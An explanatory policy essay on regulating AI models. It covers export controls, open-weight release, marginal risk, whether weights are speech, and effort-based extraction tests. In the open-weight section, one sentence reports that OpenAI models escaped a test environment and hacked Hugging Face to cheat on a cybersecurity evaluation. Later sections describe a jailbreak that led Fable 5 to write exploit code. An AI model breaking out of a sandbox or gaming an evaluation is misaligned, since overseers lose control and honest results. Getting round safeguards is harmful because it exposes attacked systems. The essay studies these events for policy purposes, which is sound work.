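On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM, 2026) and science ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. One proposed ban covers technology for using AI to generate and alter malicious software. According to the business magazine Caixin (2026), the restrictions would apply to models with more than two trillion parameters, or weights. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and exporters must register certain transfers until the final rules take effect.

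Xie and Huang (2026) report that the commerce ministry counts installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad as an export. It does not count letting foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, or running a lightweight version on a device. A foreign user may get the same answers either way, but only the first arrangement transfers the technology. The distinction is sensible for a government that wants to keep control, since a Chinese company can close a foreign user's account but cannot take back a model installed on a customer's servers.

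The rules on open release fit that aim less well. Technology that is already public is exempt, and companies that publish restricted models in future would get a nearly automatic licence, so a company could face closer scrutiny for supplying one foreign customer than for publishing the weights to everyone. The ministry says the easier licences are meant to support open-source development. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have already completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad.

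The licence still gives Beijing a legal way to delay or stop a release. Catherine Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), reads the proposal as a signal that the government could cut off the supply, though it is not doing so now. Webster had reached a similar view in August in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He noted that Xi Jinping had called for both openness and stronger control of risks in the same speech.

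### The marginal-risk argument

Supporters of open release argue that governments should compare a new model with what people can already get. If an attacker can download DeepSeek, stopping OpenAI from publishing a similar model deprives legitimate users of it without hindering the attacker. The argument is persuasive for a single release, and the comparison keeps regulators from counting textbook information against a model.

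The estimated risk of releasing a model's weights depends heavily on which models it is compared with. A closed model may have the same ability as a new open one, but its developer can block an attacker's account or improve a filter. Releasing the weights removes those safeguards, so it can add risk even when it adds no new ability. Wallace and colleagues therefore compared gpt-oss with other open models as well as with the closed model o3.

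They also identify a harder problem. A series of releases could raise the danger to an unacceptable level even if each added only a little. If $R_0$ is the initial risk and $R_i$ the risk after release $i$, the total increase after $n$ releases is the sum of the marginal risks:

$$(R_1-R_0) + (R_2-R_1) + \dots + (R_n-R_{n-1}) = R_n-R_0.$$

If a regulator allowed any release that raises the risk by no more than 5 points on some scale, twenty releases that each add 4 points would all pass, and together they would add 80. This could happen without bad faith, because each company could truthfully cite the previous release as its baseline.

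Regulators could avoid this problem by also setting an absolute limit, as Wallace and colleagues recommend. Supporters of openness can reply that a limit in one country doesn't stop developers from publishing models in another. This is a strong objection if only one country adopts the limit, but it doesn't justify publishing the first model to cross a dangerous threshold, because attackers would not yet have an equivalent to download.

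### Research, competition and defence

Much of what outsiders know about the contents of models comes from open weights. Researchers used Llama's token probabilities to measure how much of *The Da Vinci Code* it had memorized, and they retrained models to show that unlearning had hidden facts instead of removing them. With a closed chatbot, they would have had to rely on its answers or the developer's tests. A rule that discouraged open release could therefore make it harder to regulate what models know.

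Open models also help people who could never train their own. Just Security argues that universities, startups and most governments will build on open models, adapting them to local languages and laws. It adds that if the United States stopped producing them, users would turn to Chinese ones. Competition from free models also limits what the large American companies can charge.

Open-weight models can help defenders, as a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed. Uren reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and hacked the company to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the malicious code it needed to submit. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without the data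 leaving its own computers.

The best reply is that most of these benefits do not require releasing the most capable model immediately. Universities can study memorization in an older model, and a delay of a few months for testing would still leave small businesses with many good alternatives. Developers can also give vetted defenders a closed model with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. But vetting takes time and lets companies choose who is protected. When Hugging Face needed help during an incident, it could use an open model without anyone's permission.

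Export controls would be an especially blunt way to impose such limits. According to a second Just Security article, developers would have to check who their users were, which they can't do if anyone can download the model. The controls would also do little about domestic misuse.

### Weights as protected speech

In the United States, a ban on publishing weights would face a constitutional challenge. Courts have treated computer code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Supporters of open release argue that weights deserve the same protection, since researchers publish them to share results and others study them to learn how models work. A licence requirement would be especially vulnerable because judges are most suspicious of rules that require permission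 before publication.

The case for treating weights as speech is weaker than the case for source code. Programmers write source code that other programmers can read, whereas training software sets the weights, and nobody can understand a model by reading the numbers. Even if weights are speech, the government may regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online. The order targeted the program's ability to unlock films, not any idea it expressed.

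No US court appears to have decided how these rulings apply to model weights. *Corley* would help a government that restricted a model for its ability to break into computer networks without human help, since that ability is a function. It would help much less if the government restricted the model because its weights contained facts about biological viruses. That restriction would look more like a ban on publishing a biology book, especially if the same facts were available in libraries.

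## Arguments over where a rule should apply

Lawmakers could avoid most disputes about what weights contain by regulating only what a model outputs or what people do with it. Some people would instead regulate the model itself or the company that built it. A middle option is to base rules on how much effort it takes to get particular content out of a model.

### The case for judging outputs and uses

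One argument for judging outputs is that a model's knowledge does no harm until someone uses it. A novel stored in a model's weights doesn't reduce its author's sales until someone reads it, and a model's knowledge of viruses makes nobody ill until someone acts on it. The law treats people in much the same way, since a chemist commits no crime by knowing how to make nerve gas. Outputs are also easier to examine, because a court can compare a chatbot's answer with a book, but nobody can list everything a model has memorized. Lemley and Cooper prefer an output rule for copyright for similar reasons.

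*AI safety is not a model property*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), makes the best-known argument of this kind about dangerous abilities. The text of a phishing email is that of an ordinary email, which may warn of an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees, so the only reliable way for a developer to stop its model from writing phishing emails would be to stop it from writing emails at all.

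Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem in other fields. Most of a bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards. They cite research finding that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

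They would therefore put most defences where attackers use the outputs, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites, which already catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. They also expect monitoring accounts to work better than judging single requests. An analyst who reviews hundreds of queries from one account, perhaps after an attack, has far more evidence of the user's purpose than a model has when it receives one question.

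The phishing example counts against output rules as well as model rules, because a filter cannot distinguish the email from an innocent one either. It supports a rule about use, such as a law against fraud. Output rules work better for content that is objectionable however it is used. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for two kinds, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and memorized copyrighted text. They originally gave intimate images made without consent as an example, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person agreed.

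Critics of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, worried about its effect on innovation. The bill covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2024), objected that a model's creator cannot rule out harmful uses, just as the developer of a web browser or calculator cannot. He expected that liability would allow only big companies with large legal teams to build models, and he proposed regulating high-risk applications in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice.

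a16z's *Regulate AI Use Not AI Development*, published by a venture capital firm with investments in AI, adds that earlier technology laws covered browsers and websites and left the underlying protocols alone. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, also prefers to apply existing laws sector by sector.

Rules about use can be burdensome too. In 2025 Texas considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a firm might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post.

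Narayanan and Kapoor wrote before models could carry out whole attacks. An agent that finds a flaw, breaks into a network and copies the files has much more context than a model that writes one email, although that context may still not show whether the network's owner commissioned the attack as a test. Narayanan and Kapoor foresaw such agents and wanted testers to look for automated attacks so that defenders would have early warning. Their approach therefore still requires someone to test the limits of what a model can do. They would use the results mainly to prepare defences, whereas the EU's Code also uses them to decide whether a release is acceptable.

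### The case for judging the model

O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The argument for examining the model is strongest where the safeguards outside it may fail.

Within days of Anthropic releasing Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code exploiting one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the researchers' report as the reason for the export controls that led the company to switch the model off. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, notes that others attribute the controls to Anthropic's sharing of a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications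 company, or to its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses.

Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass exposed little of what Fable's weights make possible. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* concedes that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic also expects people to eventually find universal jailbreaks, which unblock a wide range of abilities at once. If that is right, a filter delays attackers, and what the weights contain determines how much they gain when it fails.

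After the incident, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. But if one request in 100 got through at random, someone who made 300 requests would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the risk is lower, because Anthropic monitors for such attempts and says the answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs.

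A company can usually correct a filter after the first bad output, but some harms cannot be undone. The appendices to the EU's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), list features that contribute to systemic risk, including damage that is permanent or extremely hard to repair and harm that a small number of people can cause. They also treat the ease of removing a model's safeguards or stealing its weights as a source of risk. A rule that applies only after a harmful output would come too late to prevent an engineered epidemic, and it would do little for someone whose address a chatbot has already revealed to a stalker.

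Output rules also reward developers for hiding what a model knows instead of removing it. Training a model to refuse costs far less than retraining it without the unwanted data, and a model trained either way can pass a test of outputs. The Chinese models that withhold facts about Tiananmen Square could do well on such a test, as could a model whose knowledge of hazardous biology returns after a little further training. The Munich judges and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) give developers more reason to remove text and facts, because neither accepts a filter alone.

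The comparison with the chemist also fails here, because people can't copy her memory onto thousands of computers or train away her reluctance to help a poisoner, the way they routinely do with model weights.

A law about models also has to define which models it covers. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives practical reasons for using training compute, the number of operations used in training. Officials can measure and verify it fairly easily, it correlates strongly with ability among models of the same type, and a high threshold exempts small developers. But the correlation is unreliable across types. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics in 2024, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Models like o1-mini also do better with more time to think about a question, which doesn't add to their training compute.

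*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, a 2025 paper, advises lawmakers to use technical proxies of this kind sparingly and to consider the whole chain of events leading to a harm, in which the AI system is only one link. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the government's AI testing centre develop a definition based on capabilities. Such a definition would match the danger better, but officials would not know whether the law covered a model until someone had tested it.

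In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any scheme for licensing model weights, whether or not the weights turn out to be speech.

### Regulating the developer

In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, Ball had criticised SB 1047 for regulating models instead of people's conduct with them. In their 2025 paper, he and Ramakrishnan argue that models and uses are both poor primary targets, and that the law should mainly cover large frontier AI companies. Their sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI.

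They do not choose among the duties such a law might impose. The lightest law would require companies to disclose their riskiest activities and any dangerous abilities they found. A stricter one might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and the strictest would require constant inspection, much like that of nuclear power plants.

Some dangers do not come from any one model. Suppose a company has a powerful agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that contains some. Each may look acceptable alone, but the agent could use the weaker model's information. A company might also run dozens of small models together, each below a compute threshold, or let a foreign government steal a training method that would produce equally dangerous weights elsewhere.

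Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, and a failure inside a company that runs a chatbot for millions of people can do the same to the chatbot. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time, by contrast, because a drugmaker's actions do not usually make a drug riskier after it leaves the factory.

This approach also avoids having to define a "new" model, which is difficult when developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust existing ones. A company could instead report at regular intervals on major new abilities in any model it is "training, storing, or deploying". This duty would cover latent abilities in a model that no customer has used.

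Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, similarly wants policy to shift away from outputs and outcomes, towards the companies that build models and towards control over data and computing power. American states have partly adopted this approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law is a hybrid that defines frontier models by training compute but puts its heaviest duties on large developers.

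Federal officials are considering a self-regulatory body, according to Lawfare. Its rules would be legally binding on every frontier developer, and a company could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules would be stifling.

A developer might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that the few firms at the frontier could hardly do this unnoticed. They have no good answer to the problem that models well behind the frontier may also become dangerous. Someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model, for example, spends far less than $1 billion.

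The proposal also does little for an author or a private citizen. An author who suspects that a model contains her novel needs to know whether it does, however much the developer spends. Regulating developers is a good way to decide who has to test, but it doesn't settle how to judge the results.

### Three tests of effort

Under an effort-based rule, a model whose contents are easy to obtain can break the rule even if it refuses requests for them. Traces that nobody could realistically recover do not count against a model. Data protection, copyright and safety policy each have a version of this rule, but they differ in whose effort counts.

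The EDPB considers anyone reasonably likely to try to extract data from a model, including people with leaked weights. Lemley and Cooper expect judges in copyright cases to count only straightforward extraction. The EU's Code tells companies to match the abilities of likely misusers when testing their models.

Suppose a model gives a certain answer once in 1,000 attempts. If the answer is a private address, a regulator could easily conclude that the model contains personal data. If it is a page of a novel, Lemley and Cooper think there is probably no copy. If it is a working attack on a company's network, a criminal would keep trying until the model produced it.

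There are good reasons for the tests to differ. In discussing whether hidden copies are trivial, Lemley and Cooper point out that few people would make 1,000 attempts to get a novel from a model when they can borrow it from a library. But a person's address may be available nowhere else, and an attack may be worth millions to a criminal. The tests also differ in their consequences, since the data protection and copyright tests determine the model's legal status, while the safety test estimates a risk that safeguards can reduce.

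The tests also have different legal force. The EDPB's opinion interprets a binding regulation, the Code is voluntary, and the copyright test is a forecast of how American judges will rule.

None of the three defines effort as a number, but a simple model shows what a number would have to include. Let $F$ be the one-off cost of getting past the safeguards, $c$ the price of a query and $q$ the chance that a query succeeds. The expected cost of the first success is

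$$F + \frac{c}{q}.$$

If fine-tuning costs $500, a query costs a tenth of a cent and an address appears once in 10,000 answers, the first person to obtain it should expect to pay $510. But that person can share the fine-tuned model. If 99 others each use it to find one address, the average cost for the 100 people falls to $15. A test that measures only the cost of the first extraction can therefore make the information look much safer than it is.

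Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and it allows for this kind of sharing. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker models;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how little skill and repetition it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people can find the technique.

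Anthropic has an interest in such a scale because it objected to losing a product over one narrow bypass. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. That objection is sound if any successful jailbreak is enough to rule out a model, since every current model would fail. A government could use the same four criteria to decide when to act, if someone other than the developer checked the scores.

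### One model released three ways

A hypothetical model has memorized a copyrighted novel and a private citizen's home address, and it can break into company networks. Without filters, it continues the novel from a short excerpt and gives the address in one answer out of 10,000. It refuses to attack networks, but fine-tuning removes the refusal. The developer first sells access to a chatbot with filters for all three. It then lets customers fine-tune their own versions, which the filters do not cover, and finally publishes the weights.

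| Release | Novel: is extraction straightforward? | Address: is anyone reasonably likely to obtain it? | Skill: what could likely misusers do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered chatbot | Unclear: easy for the developer, hard for customers | Unlikely through queries, but a regulator must also consider leaked weights | Little, if the safeguards withstand jailbreaks |
| Fine-tuning access | Probably, unless a court considers fine-tuning too much effort | Probably: about 30,000 queries give a 95% chance | Attack networks, unless the developer detects them and closes their accounts |
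| Download | Yes | Yes, with the same number of queries and nobody monitoring them | Attack networks, with no way for the developer to stop them |

The published weights are the same ones that ran behind the filtered chatbot, so the answers change only because of what people can do with the weights. In the first row, the result for the novel is unclear because Lemley and Cooper do not specify whether the developer's effort or the customer's counts. If the developer's effort counts, the filter does not affect whether there is a copy, although it might support a defence that the copying is trivial.

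Fine-tuning gives the defendant another argument. Lemley and Cooper note that it changes the weights, so the text comes from a different model from the one the public uses. This defence is weak if the fine-tuning data did not include the novel, as with GPT-4o and *Coraline*.

Safety depends most on how a model is released. A developer could reasonably offer a model as a chatbot but refuse to publish its weights, even though the underlying ability is the same.

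### When extraction methods improve

An effort-based rule can make a lawful model unlawful without any change to its weights. Lemley and Cooper accept this consequence of their test, and they think later methods are likely to extract more training data than today's. A developer that tested carefully and found nothing could learn two years later that it had been distributing a copy of a novel. A rule about the weights themselves wouldn't make planning any easier, because the developer would still learn about the copy only when someone extracted the text.

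A fairer approach would judge a developer's past conduct by the methods known when it released the model. The standard should be demanding enough that a developer cannot ignore published research. The EU's Code defines the "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology, beyond ordinary best practice. A developer that met that standard at release would not owe damages or fines for failing to use a method invented later.

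This would not help someone whose address has become easy to extract, so the developer should also have to retest the model. Companies that sign the European Commission's Code already have such a duty for systemic risks. They run lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life, monitor the model after release, and assess it more deeply when the results or a serious incident give them reason to. A similar duty for copyright and personal data would require a company to act once it learned of a practical new extraction method, for example by updating its filters or retraining the model.

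Retesting helps much less after a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer cannot change the copies people have downloaded. The developer would need to leave a safety margin before release by testing with more money and attempts than likely attackers now use. No one knows how large that margin should be. Switching from greedy decoding to repeated sampling raised the share of Enron emails extracted from one model about sevenfold, so a single improvement in extraction methods could eliminate a small margin.

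Progress in other models can also make an ability less worrying. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, could also have found the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 identified after the Amazon bypass, so blocking Fable would have denied attackers little. A rule that requires developers to retest should therefore let them relax safeguards as well as tighten them.

### The incentive not to look

Developers may prefer not to know what their models contain. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company that builds the best possible test of a model's hacking skills may discover an ability it cannot stop people from misusing. It would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a dangerous model, so it is better off if it does "not find out in the first place". Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same objection to laws that apply only once a model has shown dangerous properties. This is serious because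 the public relies heavily on developers' own research to learn about these properties.

One remedy is to base the duty to test on something a company cannot avoid knowing, such as its spending or the compute it used. Another is to protect companies that test properly. CSET explains that regulators presume a company complies with the AI Act if it follows the EU's Code, which gives developers a strong incentive to sign. The Code also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

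These protections do not extend to private copyright claims. A developer that measures how much of a novel its model has memorized may produce evidence that the author could use in court. Lawmakers could limit the use of such results in court when the developer had acted on them promptly, but authors would lose some of their best evidence. A narrower protection would reduce the damages and leave the evidence available. Any safe harbour should cover only testing and reporting, since a company that finds a dangerous ability and ignores it deserves no protection.

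Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to lead the tests, because outsiders have less reason to avoid bad news. They add that outside groups have their own interests, and that a few effective altruism organisations funded much of the early evidence on AI and biological weapons. Publishing the methods and letting a second group repeat the tests would help with both problems.

### Who has to prove what

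Failing to extract knowledge from a model cannot prove that the knowledge is absent, so no developer could satisfy a rule that required such proof. An effort-based rule only requires the developer to show that a stated amount of effort fails to extract it.

A better prompt might still succeed, so the quality of the search matters as much as the number of queries. Rigorous testing, as the Code describes it, includes large enough samples, repeated tests with stronger and weaker prompts and safeguards, and enough documentation for others to reproduce the results. A company that did all this could credibly say that likely attackers would fail, but not that the model lacked the knowledge they wanted.

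Some doubt will remain, and the burden of proof determines which side it counts against. Under the GDPR, a company must demonstrate compliance, so doubt about an address counts against the developer. In a copyright case, the claimant must normally prove that a copy exists, so doubt about a novel favours the developer. The Code requires a safety margin, so at least part of the doubt about a dangerous skill counts against the developer.

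This allocation suits private citizens, who can't be expected to run 30,000 queries to find out whether a model has memorized their address. It is harder on authors. A large publisher can pay for an extraction study, but it needs the developer's cooperation or a court order to see a closed model's token probabilities.
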